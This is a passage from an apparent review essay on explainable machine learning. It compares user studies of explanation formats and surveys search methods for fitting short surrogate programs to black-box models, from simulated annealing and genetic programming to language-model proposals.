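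According to estimates from the CoXAM model, people who did the sums on wine were right only 48.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while those who went by impression were right 73.3% of the time. On mushrooms, doing the sums worked better than going by impression, with 62.7% right against 52.8%. Rawshan and colleagues think the arithmetic was easier there because the numbers were smaller. CoXAM's accuracy correlated closely with people's across the conditions of the experiment (0.91), but the model had been fitted to those same people. For the mushroom tree, a much cruder model that follows the tree and sometimes makes random errors did slightly better than CoXAM on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

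In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) kept the rules the same and changed only their presentation. They showed 231 participants clips of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. After each of four clips, participants chose what the car would do next from five options and said how confident they were. Participants then answered the same four questions again with one of four explanations of the car's policy: a decision tree, the same tree written as an if-else program, text generated from the tree with a template, or simplified text with indentation.

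The main measure is a score that Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, set out in an earlier report of the experiment:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The left sum covers the answers given with the explanation, and the right sum covers those given without it. Someone who gets two of the four right without the explanation, with a confidence of 0.6 each time, has a right sum of 0. If they then get three right with the explanation, with a confidence of 0.8 each time, their left sum is 1.6 and their score is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6. Scores can range from −8 to 8.

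Compared with the simplified text, the tree raised the score by an estimated 2.5 points and the program by 1.4. People with the tree also got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, a large difference. Neither report gives a significant difference between the tree and the program.

The tree's lead over the simplified text was about 2.2 points smaller for people with little computing experience, and the program's lead was 1.4 points smaller. If these estimates add up in the usual way, most of the tree's lead and all of the program's disappear for this group. So the better predictions may have come mainly from people with some experience, although only 46 of the 231 reported any. Tambwekar and colleagues make a stronger claim, that people with little experience predicted better with the simplified text.

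Even readers who can program may find a program-like layout hard to follow. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students, all with a background in machine learning and familiar with programming, on two surrogates for their diabetes forest. One was a tree with 31 nodes, and the other was a much shorter rule list laid out as an if-then-else program. Over five questions, the students did better with the tree (p = 0.02).

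One question required participants to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly. For the corresponding question about the tree, 91% did. In a tree, such patients are all below one branch, but in a list the reader has to work out which later rules an earlier one has made irrelevant. Bastani and colleagues give another example from the same list. Age appears in the first and sixth rules, so a reader has to consider the four rules in between to see how age affects risk.

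This comparison covered only one tree and one list, and the questions had to differ slightly to fit each. The same students also answered three questions about a 15-node tree and a decision set for a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, and the difference between the two was not significant.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites two older results. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists, so rule lists have now done worse than both trees and sets. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), whose comparison the 2016 paper singled out, found that people judging credit applications were most accurate with decision tables. Decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with an output for each,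 have been largely missing from the later debate.

### Why studies disagree about rules and weights

Rawshan and colleagues review earlier comparisons of rules with weights and show that the findings conflict. In some forward tasks, anchors, which are a type of rule, helped people predict more precisely and with less effort. But Hase and Bansal (2020) found that LIME, which uses weights, improved people's predictions more than rule-based explanations did. Slack and colleagues (2019) found decision trees easier to use than logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. On counterfactual questions, Hase and Bansal found that neither type was clearly better, while Arora and colleagues (2022), who had people edit texts, found an advantage for weights.

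Some of the conflict probably comes from how studies measure success. If people may decline to answer when an anchor does not apply, anchors will look good, because the few predictions people make from them are usually right. If people must answer every time, LIME's weights at least give them some basis for an answer.

Size also affects trees and linear surrogates differently. A reader makes at most three comparisons to get a prediction from a tree of depth three, even if the tree tests seven features, but has to use every weight to get an exact prediction from a linear surrogate. A study will therefore tend to favour whichever form takes fewer steps to read, such as a shallow tree over a dozen weights or three weights over a deep tree.

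The data can matter even when the task and the sizes stay the same. In the experiment by Rawshan and colleagues, the tree led by 13 points on the mushroom data but had no clear lead on the wine data. This result is decent evidence for the 2016 premise that different domains need different forms of explanation. It also means a study with one data set cannot establish which form is more intuitive in general.

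### Knowing what to change

People were much worse at changing the network's output than at predicting it. On wine, the group with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and the group with the tree 26.8%. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. Some of the drop was inevitable, because a random guess between two outputs is right half the time, but a person changing an input has to pick one of six features, a direction and an amount.

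The students who thought aloud while using the weights usually worked backwards from the total. One needed to bring a total of 290 below zero, so they divided 290 by 90, the weight on the mushroom's height, and considered reducing the height by 4. Others chose the feature with the largest weight and adjusted it until they felt the output would change.

Students with the tree moved a feature across a threshold, either at the top of the tree or at the last test before the leaf. The top threshold is easy to remember, but crossing it does not always change the output. In the lender's tree, for example, an applicant with a guarantor and savings is approved whether or not they are young. The last test is a better choice because the leaf on the other branch usually has the opposite output.

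Some students in both groups repeated a change they had made earlier, which was the least accurate strategy. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the tree group's attempts to this strategy.

Even a perfect reader can fail at this task, because a surrogate can be right about most outputs but wrong about a larger share of changes. The lender's linear surrogate, `2*guarantor + savings + young >= 3`, is wrong only about Ben, one of eight kinds of applicant. Each kind can change any of three facts, which makes 24 possible changes. The surrogate is wrong about the effect of the six changes that start or end at Ben, so it is right about 87.5% of the outputs but only 75% of the changes. For instance, an older applicant with neither a guarantor nor savings only needs savings to be approved, but no single change brings the surrogate's total up to 3.

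The problem was probably worse in the experiment, because people were told to change a feature as little as possible. A small change puts the input just past the surrogate's threshold, but the network's output may change at a different point.

When CoXAM's simulated readers moved a wine across one of the tree's thresholds with the tree on screen, the tree's output changed 61.3% of the time, but the network's changed only 33.2% of the time. When they worked backwards from the weights, the linear surrogate's output changed 57.0% of the time and the network's 47.3%. If real readers are similar, the tree group did badly on wine mainly because the tree had the network's thresholds in the wrong places, and much less because they misread the tree. The simulated readers also succeeded more often when they overshot the threshold by a wider margin, so someone using a surrogate to decide what to change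 should probably overshoot too.

### Remembering the explanation

Hiding the tree reduced the accuracy of people's predictions from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy for people given the weights or the hybrid. With the explanation hidden, the weights group scored 72.3% on wine, more than eight points above the tree group. On mushrooms, though, the weights group's accuracy had less room to fall, because it was only 65.6% with the weights visible.

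CoXAM includes an account of why trees are harder to remember. It stores an explanation as separate pieces and, following a theory of memory called ACT-R, gives each piece an activation:

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-0.5}\Big) - m + \varepsilon$$

Here *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the person's *j*-th use of the piece, *m* is the number of details that don't match what they are trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The person recalls the piece with the highest activation, if that activation is above a threshold. Without noise or mismatch, a piece used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.3, and one used four times, each about 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −0.9. Practice therefore makes a piece easier to recall, and people confuse similar pieces, such as two thresholds for the same feature.

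A person has to remember one thing for each weight in a linear model, but three for each test in a decision tree: the feature, the threshold and where the branch leads. The output at the leaf is one more, so following a path through a tree of depth three means remembering ten things. Someone with a 95% chance of remembering each one, independently of the others, would complete the path only about 60% of the time. Someone who forgets one of a linear model's six weights still has the other five, and may only need to remember whether each was positive or negative.

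The instructions may have added to the difference. In the tutorials the paper reproduces, the one for weights suggests concentrating on features that usually make a large contribution. The one for the tree offers no such shortcut and tells people they don't need to copy the tree down, because they will see it again.

How much it matters which family people understand best depends on how they will use the explanation. A doctor who studies a surrogate model once and then sees patients all week has to remember it, whereas a rejected applicant can reread the explanation in the letter.

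### Liking it

People sometimes prefer an explanation that helps them less. In the highway experiment, they rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, although both had raised their prediction scores more. They also rated the program harder to use than each of the other three versions and said they would be less inclined to use it than the simplified text. Trust did not differ significantly among the four versions.

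Experience changed these ratings too. People rated the simplified text more useful than the program by an estimated 47.6 points, and computing experience reduced this lead by 19.7 points. If that is the reduction for each step on the four-step scale of experience, the most experienced people would have rated the program more useful than the text. Experience also reduced the text's lead in ease of use. This gives some support to the 2016 premise that different users need different forms, at least for what people like.

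Tambwekar and Gombolay also asked people to describe the experience in their own words. People with little programming experience often found the program confusing or discouraging. One called it "functionally useless", and another said it had made them doubt their first answer. But one person also thought several sentences in the text should have been combined, and another ignored the text and relied on their impression of the video.

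The last comment is a good reason to care whether people like an explanation, since one they ignore cannot help them. But ratings are poor evidence of understanding, and things unrelated to the explanation can also affect them. Before the questions, half of the videos showed the car finishing safely and half showed it crashing, although the policy was the same. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the explained car, but their prediction scores were no lower. Rawshan and colleagues left ratings out of their model because earlier work had often found that ratings did not correlate with tests of understanding.

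### Whether shorter is clearer

Complexity penalties are based on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to read. To test which kinds of length matter, Narayanan and colleagues wrote decision sets by hand and recruited 600 people, 100 for each of six experiments. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suited them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For each question, participants saw facts about an alien, a decision set and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. This task, called verification, is a little easier than forward simulation because the answer is already given.

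Narayanan and colleagues varied the number of lines (two, six or ten), the number of terms in each output, how often the same conditions came up, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions. For example, one rule might define an alien who is coughing or checking the news as "windy", and a later rule would refer to "windy". The alternative was to write out the combination wherever it was needed.

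The table gives the estimated effect on response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in the output | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 |

Extra output terms had no significant effect after correction for the number of tests, and repetition had a significant effect only for recipes. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added roughly half a minute. People also liked the rules less as the number of lines grew.

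Accuracy hardly changed. In the medicine experiments, it fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600. The remaining participants would probably respond to a harder question by taking longer.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to forward and counterfactual questions. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern held across the tasks and both subjects.

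These results suggest that a simple node count is a poor complexity penalty. If a program mentions `savings` twice, the second mention adds as much to the penalty as any other node, but a reader may barely notice it. A line that defines something new may take far more effort to understand than its node count suggests.

Rawshan and colleagues also varied size, comparing trees of depth two with trees of depth three, and linear models with three weights with those with six. They found no significant effect on accuracy. This fits the alien experiments, where extra length mostly made people take more time. The range of sizes was also narrow, since the larger tree adds only one comparison to the longest path.

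Other studies disagree about whether length reduces accuracy. According to the review by Narayanan and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found that people predicted a model's house prices less accurately from longer explanations. But Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that larger models can sometimes be easier to understand. The 31-node tree that beat a shorter rule list is another example. Accuracy seems to depend on how much a person has to read to answer the question, and a large tree with a clear path can require less reading than a short list.

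A short explanation may also leave out something the reader needs. The one-word program `guarantor` explains Ana's approval and is very easy to read. But a reader relying on it would expect the lender to approve Dee, who has a guarantor but is not young and has no savings. In a study of a recommendation system, Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that complete explanations were important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked.

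The 2016 prototype's limit of seven nodes does not follow from George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a familiar group, which is why the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. One item can likewise cover several nodes. The 35-node medical list, for example, breaks into a few familiar statements about patients.

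### What the experiments test about programs

The program in the highway experiment was a decision tree in another layout. It had no arithmetic, no reused results and no conditions that a tree could not express. The experiment therefore fairly tests whether people can read if-else code, but not whether they benefit from the extra expressiveness of programs. The same is true of Bastani and colleagues' rule list. A fair test of that expressiveness would compare the 14-node program with the 22-leaf tree for the third lender, who asks young applicants for three of five documents. People might well find a tree that large harder to understand than the program.

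Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) came closer to testing the form of the logic. According to Tambwekar and colleagues, the study used policies written in different logical languages, such as an *or* of *ands* and an *and* of *ors*. These languages still cover only the logical part of a program language, without its arithmetic.

The hybrid group in the wine and mushroom experiment saw a complete tree on some trials and a complete set of weights on others. They never saw a conditional with a weighted sum inside it, which programs allow. Having both forms gave them no clear advantage. CoXAM's estimates suggest that they mostly relied on the tree, even on wine, where using the weights would have been slightly more accurate. The tree was quicker, at about 9 seconds per prediction, compared with 11 for the weights.

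Hayete and Bienkowska (2004) found that people preferred trees whose tests each use a single feature over trees whose tests combine several, which counts mildly against mixtures. A program such as `a+b+c+d+e >= 3 if young else savings` contains a combined test. But counting yeses is much easier than comparing a sum of awkward decimals with a threshold, so the preference may not apply to such programs.

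The most relevant evidence concerns programs with named parts. Schmid and colleagues (2016) studied logic programs learned from examples, in which the learner can introduce its own intermediate concepts. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the study found that recognisable concepts sometimes helped people work out more quickly what the program would do. This seems to contradict the alien experiments, where naming a concept slowed people down by 12 to 15 seconds.

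The two results may be compatible. The names in the alien experiments were arbitrary, and people had to learn new ones for each alien. Every named concept was also necessary for the answer, so nobody could skip a definition. A program can be kinder to its reader:

```
enough_documents = a+b+c+d+e >= 3
enough_documents if young else savings
```

The name is meaningful here, and anyone checking an older applicant can ignore the line that defines it. The 2016 language had no variables, so its programs could not name anything this way.

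## Finding a short program by local search

The fifth premise of the 2016 argument is that a search can find a short program that fits the black box near the case. Gradient descent, the usual way to fit neural networks, does not work well here because it adjusts numbers a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the loss, and no program lies halfway between `guarantor and savings` and `guarantor or savings`. Even a numeric condition such as `income > 900` gives no useful direction. Moving the threshold to 901 changes an output only if one of the copies has an income between the two, so the loss stays flat and then jumps.

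Greedy splitting fails for a different reason. When a tree learner splits a node, it divides the cases between two branches and can then work on each branch separately. Every input passes through most parts of a program, so those parts have no separate cases to work on, and half of a good program may be useless on its own. For example, parity can be written as a short product of terms, but the first term alone, `(0.5-a) < 0`, is right only half the time.

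Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) note in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that gradient descent works in some restricted languages, but that more expressive ones are often full of discontinuities. Fitting a program in those languages therefore means trying out whole programs. Local search does this by making small edits to a candidate program and using a score to decide whether to keep each edit.

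### The 2016 prototype

Singh and colleagues could not find an existing program finder that would accept any loss they chose, so they built their own. It treats each candidate as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and features or constants at the ends. The lender's program has four nodes:

```
if-else
  test:       young
  if true:    guarantor
  otherwise:  savings
```

The prototype repeats four steps:

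1. Make a random edit that grows, shrinks or replaces part of the tree and leaves a valid expression.
2. Reject the result if it has eight or more nodes. Below that, length costs nothing.
3. Run the new program on the altered copies of the case and compare its outputs with the black box's.
4. Accept or reject the edit by simulated annealing, then lower the temperature slightly.

The loss in step 3 is the negative of the weighted F1 score. If *TP* is the total weight of the copies that both the program and the black box approve, *FP* the weight of those that only the program approves, and *FN* the weight of those that only the black box approves, then

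$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A perfect program scores 1. The formula leaves out copies that both the program and the black box refuse, so a program cannot get a good score by refusing every copy when approvals are rare. But the score depends on which output counts as "yes", and it is too high where approvals are common. If the black box approves 90% of the copies by weight, a program that approves every copy scores 0.947.

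Simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced in 1983, is named after the slow cooling of metal. It always accepts an edit that lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If an edit raises the loss by Δ, it accepts the edit with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where *T* is the temperature. At a high temperature the search wanders almost freely, and at a low one it accepts hardly anything except improvements.

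### A search around Ana

Ana is young, has a guarantor and has no savings. Suppose the copies are the eight kinds of applicant and each changed fact halves a copy's weight, so copies with zero, one, two and three changes have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Ben differs from Ana in all three facts, so he now has a weight of 0.125.

The program `guarantor` correctly approves copies with a total weight of 1.75. It wrongly approves Dee, who has a weight of 0.5, and wrongly refuses Ben, so its score is 3.5/4.125, or 0.848. Four programs matter for this search:

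| Program | Nodes | Wrong about | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `guarantor` | 1 | Dee and Ben | 0.848 |
| `young and guarantor` | 3 | Ben, and older applicants with both a guarantor and savings | 0.889 |
| `guarantor and (young or savings)` | 5 | Ben | 0.966 |
| `guarantor if young else savings` | 4 | nobody | 1 |

To keep the example small, we leave out arithmetic and constants and assume three kinds of edit. Growing puts a node under a new operator and fills the operator's other arguments with random features. Shrinking replaces an operator with one of its own arguments. Replacing swaps one feature for another, or swaps *and* for *or*.

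The full program is then one edit away from `guarantor`, but there are 27 ways to put `guarantor` under a conditional and only one of them is right. The search may easily try `young and guarantor` first, and will accept it as an improvement. It may then improve the program again by expanding `young` into `young or savings`.

A search that accepted only improvements would get stuck at that point and return `guarantor and (young or savings)`, and a reader would conclude that being young never hurts. To express that youth helps some applicants and hurts others, a program needs either a conditional or a second mention of youth under a *not*. Either addition would increase the program from five nodes to eight.

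Annealing can escape by accepting worse programs for a while. At a temperature of 0.1, it accepts the step back from the five-node program to `young and guarantor` with probability 0.46. The next step back, to `guarantor`, lowers the score by 0.040 and is accepted with probability e<sup>−0.40</sup>, or about 0.67. From there the full program is one edit away again. At a temperature of 0.01, the two probabilities are about 0.0005 and 0.02, so the search has to escape before the temperature drops that low.

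The search can avoid the second step back by putting `young and guarantor` under a conditional, which can give `(young and guarantor) if young else savings`. This program is also exact, but it has six nodes and uses `young` twice. The search could later shrink it to the four-node program, but the prototype's penalty is zero for both, so it doesn't favor the shorter one.

Singh and colleagues lowered the temperature logarithmically. In the textbook version, the temperature at step *k* is a constant divided by ln *k*. With a large enough constant, the probability of ending at a best program tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. But if the temperature is 0.1 at step 100, it does not reach 0.01 until step 10<sup>20</sup>. A real search with this schedule stops while it is still accepting edits that make the program worse, so it should return the best program it has seen rather than the last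 one.

### What the prototype found

The 2016 paper shows six programs, one for each of its three classifiers on the Adult census data and one for each on the hospital readmission data. Each program explains a single prediction.

Only the programs for the decision trees are easy to check, because a reader can compare them with the trees. On the Adult data, the person's path through the tree includes a test of education that makes no real difference to the result. The tree's program is more compact than those for the other two classifiers, and Singh and colleagues consider it accurate. On the readmission data, the tree's program is almost correct but assumes the patient is alive.

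An error like that can have little effect on the program's score. Suppose the black box outputs yes for half of the copies by weight, and a missing condition makes the program wrongly output yes for another 2%. The program's F1 score is still 0.98. Adding `and alive` takes two more nodes, which may exceed the limit. The omission does no harm for a living patient, but it would mislead someone who took the program as a description of the whole tree.

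The random forests needed more complicated programs, which Singh and colleagues say still make sense. But a program can make sense without matching the forest, and the paper does not give the six programs' F1 scores, although the search computes one for every candidate. It also has no user study, and no linear model, tree or rule fitted to the same copies for comparison. The prototype therefore shows that a search can produce short programs that look reasonable, but not how often they are faithful or whether they are better than the explanations LIME would have given.

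### Too many programs

The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length and with the number of features. With only *and*, *or*, *not* and conditionals, there are 15,771 expressions of at most seven nodes over the lender's three facts. With ten features there are about 1.6 million, and with 100 features about 41 billion. Allowing an eighth node adds another 16 million for ten features.

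For small problems, there is a case for using exhaustive search instead of annealing. A computer can score 1.6 million short expressions in minutes, and exhaustive search has no temperature to set and cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Carvalho and colleagues mention that program-synthesis researchers sometimes use brute force. Local search is more useful when there are many features, when programs may be longer, or when numerical constants make the list of candidates endless.

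Many of these programs are also equivalent, because the 15,771 expressions can compute at most 256 different functions of three yes-or-no facts. A small penalty per node is enough to make the shorter of two equivalent programs score better.

Ties between programs that are not equivalent are more serious. If none of the copies is an older applicant, `guarantor` and `young and guarantor` get the same score. The reader then gets one or the other by chance, unless the explainer queries the black box about someone like Dee, on whom the two programs disagree.

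The random seed can matter even without ties. One run may find the full program, while another stops at `guarantor and (young or savings)`. The simplest remedy is to run the search many times. If a single run has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of at least one success. It also helps to report how many runs ended at the same program, so that readers know to be cautious if few did.

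### Restarts and populations

The best evidence for restarts comes from programs that control a simulated robot called Karel. The robot moves around a grid, senses walls and markers, and picks markers up or puts them down. Its programs can contain loops, which the 2016 language lacked. Carvalho and colleagues searched for programs that earn a high reward, not programs that explain a black box, but the two searches are similarly difficult.

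The search uses hill climbing, which never accepts a worse candidate. It makes 250 altered copies of the current program, each time replacing a random part with a new one generated from the rules of the language. If any copy scores higher than the current program, the search continues from a higher-scoring copy. Otherwise it restarts from a new random program, up to a total of one million program evaluations.

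The systems LEAPS and HPRL try to make the space of programs smoother. They train a neural network to turn programs into lists of numbers, so that nearby lists stand for programs that behave alike, and then search among the lists. Hill climbing on the programs themselves did at least as well as both systems on all ten tasks tested. In one task, a robot earns half of the reward for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and the other half for reaching a goal in that room. Hill climbing averaged 0.84 over 32 seeds, while LEAPS and HPRL stopped at 0.50.

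To see why, Carvalho and colleagues started 10,000 climbs in each space for every task and counted how many reached a given reward. Climbs among the lists of numbers got stuck more often than climbs among programs. But even climbs among programs rarely got past half the reward on two of the hardest tasks, where much of the method's success came from restarting the search.

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, favours those with better scores, and makes new ones by random mutation and by crossover, which moves part of one program into another. Crossover can combine two mediocre programs into a good one. Around Ana, `young and guarantor` scores 0.889 and `young if young else savings` scores 0.833. Replacing the first `young` in the second program with `guarantor` from the first gives `guarantor if young else savings`, which is the lender's exact program.

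*Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming*, by Mei, Chen and colleagues, surveys the use of genetic programming both to evolve models that are readable from the start and to explain existing black boxes. *What's inside the black-box?* (Evans, Xue and Zhang, 2019) explains a black box by evolving a set of trees, none of which can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If the objectives are closeness to the black box and size, a user can compare the trees and decide how much added fidelity justifies an extra node. The paper's published code uses only the tree with the highest F1.

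Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva came closer to the 2016 proposal in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (2020). Their method, GPX, draws random points around one case and evolves a formula that reproduces the black box's outputs on them. They tested it against LIME and decision trees on 20 data sets, with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines as black boxes. All the methods explained the same 6,000 predictions, using the same 1,000 points for each.

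| | GPX | Decision tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, numerical outputs | 0.065 | 0.083 | 7.577 |
| Average agreement, yes-or-no outputs | 89.9% | 85.2% | 65.8% |

The difference between GPX and trees was significant for yes-or-no outputs but not for numerical ones. These results provide some of the support for searched formulas that the 2016 paper lacked, but that support is weaker than it looks in the table. Ferreira and colleagues measured fidelity on the same points they used for fitting, which favours flexible families, and they did not compare the sizes of the explanations. LIME's average error has a standard deviation of 36.9, so a few very bad fits may account for most of that average.

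One of their examples shows how easy it is to read too much into a formula. For a patient in a data set on diabetes, GPX explained a random forest's prediction of how far the disease would progress as

```
-67.934*S6 + bmi + 158.525
```

where *S6* is a blood measurement. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that lowering body mass index is a relevant way to slow this patient's disease. But the scikit-learn version of these data, which they say is available, rescales body mass index to values between about −0.09 and 0.17. If they used that version, the `bmi` term can change the prediction by less than 0.3 over the whole range of patients, while disease progression runs from 25 to 346. The term is close to irrelevant, and the search had little reason to remove it or to give it a better coefficient.

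### Finding the constants

Random edits are a poor way to find numeric constants. A search may try `age >= 40` and reject it because the threshold is wrong, even though age is the right feature. GPX draws its constants from −100 to 100 and has to reach useful values by mutation and by combining constants.

*Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (2017) describes the π-machine, which searches for the structure of a program and uses gradient descent to set the program's constants. The search begins with an empty program, and the π-machine keeps a queue of candidates ordered by error plus complexity. Each level of depth adds 10 to the complexity, each constant 5 and each variable 1. The π-machine takes the best candidate, finds the constant or variable to which the error is most sensitive, and tries replacing it with each suitable function. It then tunes the constants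 of all the new candidates before adding them to the queue.

One test was to explain how a neural network moves its paddle in the video game Pong. The search took 38 rounds, or about two minutes, to find the best program. This program moves the paddle towards the height of the ball, with a slightly larger coefficient on the paddle's own position, which damps the movement. A player that followed the program scored 11.1, compared with 18.9 for an optimised network and 9.3 for people.

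Gradient descent works here because these experiments allowed only addition, subtraction and scaling. Programs built from these operations are weighted sums, so the Pong program is a linear surrogate found by program search. If the language included yes-or-no tests, the flat stretches and jumps would return.

An explainer can instead find thresholds by querying the black box to see where its output changes. In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) use a method called RICE to do this. They trained a neural network to decide whether a car should stop or go, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. For each colour, RICE varied the distance in one-metre steps and kept the inputs on either side of every change in the output. With a red light, the network's output was "stop" at 59 metres and "go" at 60, so the threshold lies between those distances.

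RICE passes these inputs to a logic-program synthesiser, which looks for programs consistent with all of them and offers simpler programs first. Unlike local search, the synthesiser has no use for a candidate that is only partly right. The full problem, with 12 examples and three colours, was too large for it, so Paçacı and colleagues reduced the problem to the four examples with a red light. They report that synthesis still failed when the network's accuracy was below 90%.

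The first program RICE found was correct: when the light is red, the car stops if the distance is below 0.6 (60 metres) and otherwise goes. But the English version printed in the paper reverses the rule and tells the car to go when it is closer than 60 metres. A translation of a program should also be tested against the black box. Here, a single query would have revealed the mistake.

Finding the thresholds could also take fewer queries. RICE checks all 101 distances for each colour. If the output changes only once, a binary search finds the change in seven queries. But for amber the output changes twice in this example, since the car should keep going if it is very close or far away, and a binary search could miss both changes.

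### Growing rules greedily

Another way to manage a large search space is to restrict it to rules and build them one condition at a time. FOIL, an older algorithm, starts with a rule that covers every example and adds whichever condition gives the most information. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) builds on FOLD, a version of FOIL that can also learn exceptions.

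They illustrate FOLD with two birds that fly, a penguin and a cat. The rule that everything flies is right about two of the four animals. Restricting it to birds keeps both flyers and removes the cat, for an information gain of 2(log₂ 2/3 − log₂ 1/2), or about 0.83. No further positive condition helps, so FOLD swaps the examples and learns a rule for the birds that do *not* fly:

```
flies if bird and not exception
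exception if penguin
```

Exceptions can have their own exceptions, as in the second lender's chain of rules. This is more compact than listing every kind of bird that flies.

Greedy rule growing chooses each condition using only the examples that remain, so when few are left, an irrelevant feature may separate them by accident. To guard against this, LIME-FOLD first runs LIME on every training example and keeps only the features that LIME identifies as relevant to that example. FOLD then has fewer misleading conditions to choose from.

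Shakerin and Gupta used LIME-FOLD to explain boosted trees on ten data sets and compared it with ALEPH, an established rule-learning system. LIME-FOLD had an average F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for ALEPH, and found fewer rules on eight of the ten data sets. Giving ALEPH the LIME-filtered data did not raise its average F1, so the filter alone does not explain the improvement. For the Adult data, *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) reports nearly 130 rules with ALEPH and six with LIME-FOLD. The F1 scores measure classification performance, and neither paper separately reports how closely the rules match the boosted trees.

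The filter also carries LIME's omissions into the rules. LIME gives its largest weight to the guarantor for Ana and to savings for Ben, so keeping only one feature for each applicant would remove youth from both descriptions. Shakerin and Gupta acknowledge that LIME misses interactions between features. Shakerin adds that FOLD can still get stuck on a poor set of rules, and describes a successor, SHAP-FOLD. It replaces the greedy choice of conditions by grouping examples whose outputs depend on the same feature values and covering each group with one rule.

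### Fitting a tree and printing it as code

Another option is to skip the program search. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, fit a tree to a neural network that plays a game or controls a robot, then convert the tree to nested if-else statements in Python. Their method, INTERPRETER, takes minutes, and most of that time is spent running the game.

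INTERPRETER first adds the difference between every pair of features to the data, so that one test can check whether the ball is above the paddle. It collects situations from the game, records what the network would do in each, and fits a tree with a limited number of leaves. The tree then plays the game itself. INTERPRETER records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds these examples to the data, and fits a new tree. After ten rounds it keeps the tree that earns the most reward and removes redundant branches from the code.

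With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two when averaged over runs. They failed to control two of the simulated robots. Using differences between features was essential on the Atari games, where ordinary trees scored far below the networks even with many nodes.

The clearest benefit of code is that people can change it. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network collected divers but did not bring them to the surface, because the game gives no reward for doing so. Adding one line of code that sends the submarine up when it has a diver raised the share of games with a rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, the program sometimes used the opponent's height instead of the ball's, since the two are almost always the same. Replacing one variable name with another kept its performance from dropping when the opponent stood still.

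Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four methods' explanations of a Pong player. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER's explanation the most explainable, interpretable and trustworthy. But these ratings are opinions about a single game and don't measure understanding.

The farming example shows a problem that neither ratings nor fidelity would reveal. A human expert's rule for maize was to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80. INTERPRETER's program chose exactly the same actions, so its fidelity is perfect, but a reader would struggle to recover the three dates from it. Its first test is `nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50`, and four more tests subtract other quantities from nitrogen. A program search that penalised length and had the day as an input could have found a program that states the dates in a few short lines.

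Printing a tree as code does not add loops to it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding an evolutionary search for loops, which could, for example, apply one test to every missile in a game. In the 2025 study of control policies, several of the same researchers also printed linear models and small neural networks as Python, but they did not search for programs outside those families. A more recent approach still proposes and scores programs repeatedly, but uses a language model to write them.

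## Programs written by language models

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, including computer code. An explainer can show it some of a black box's inputs and outputs and ask for programs that would reproduce them. What follows is still a search:

1. Run each proposed program on the recorded inputs and discard any that crash.
2. Score the rest by how closely their outputs match the black box's.
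3. Put the best programs into a new prompt, with examples they got wrong, and ask for a revision.
4. After a set number of rounds, keep the program that scores best on inputs that none of the prompts contained.

Suppose the first program proposed for the lender is `guarantor`. It is wrong about Dee and Ben, neither of whom is young. Simulated annealing cannot use that fact because it receives only a score. A language model given the two mistakes could write `guarantor if young else savings` at once.

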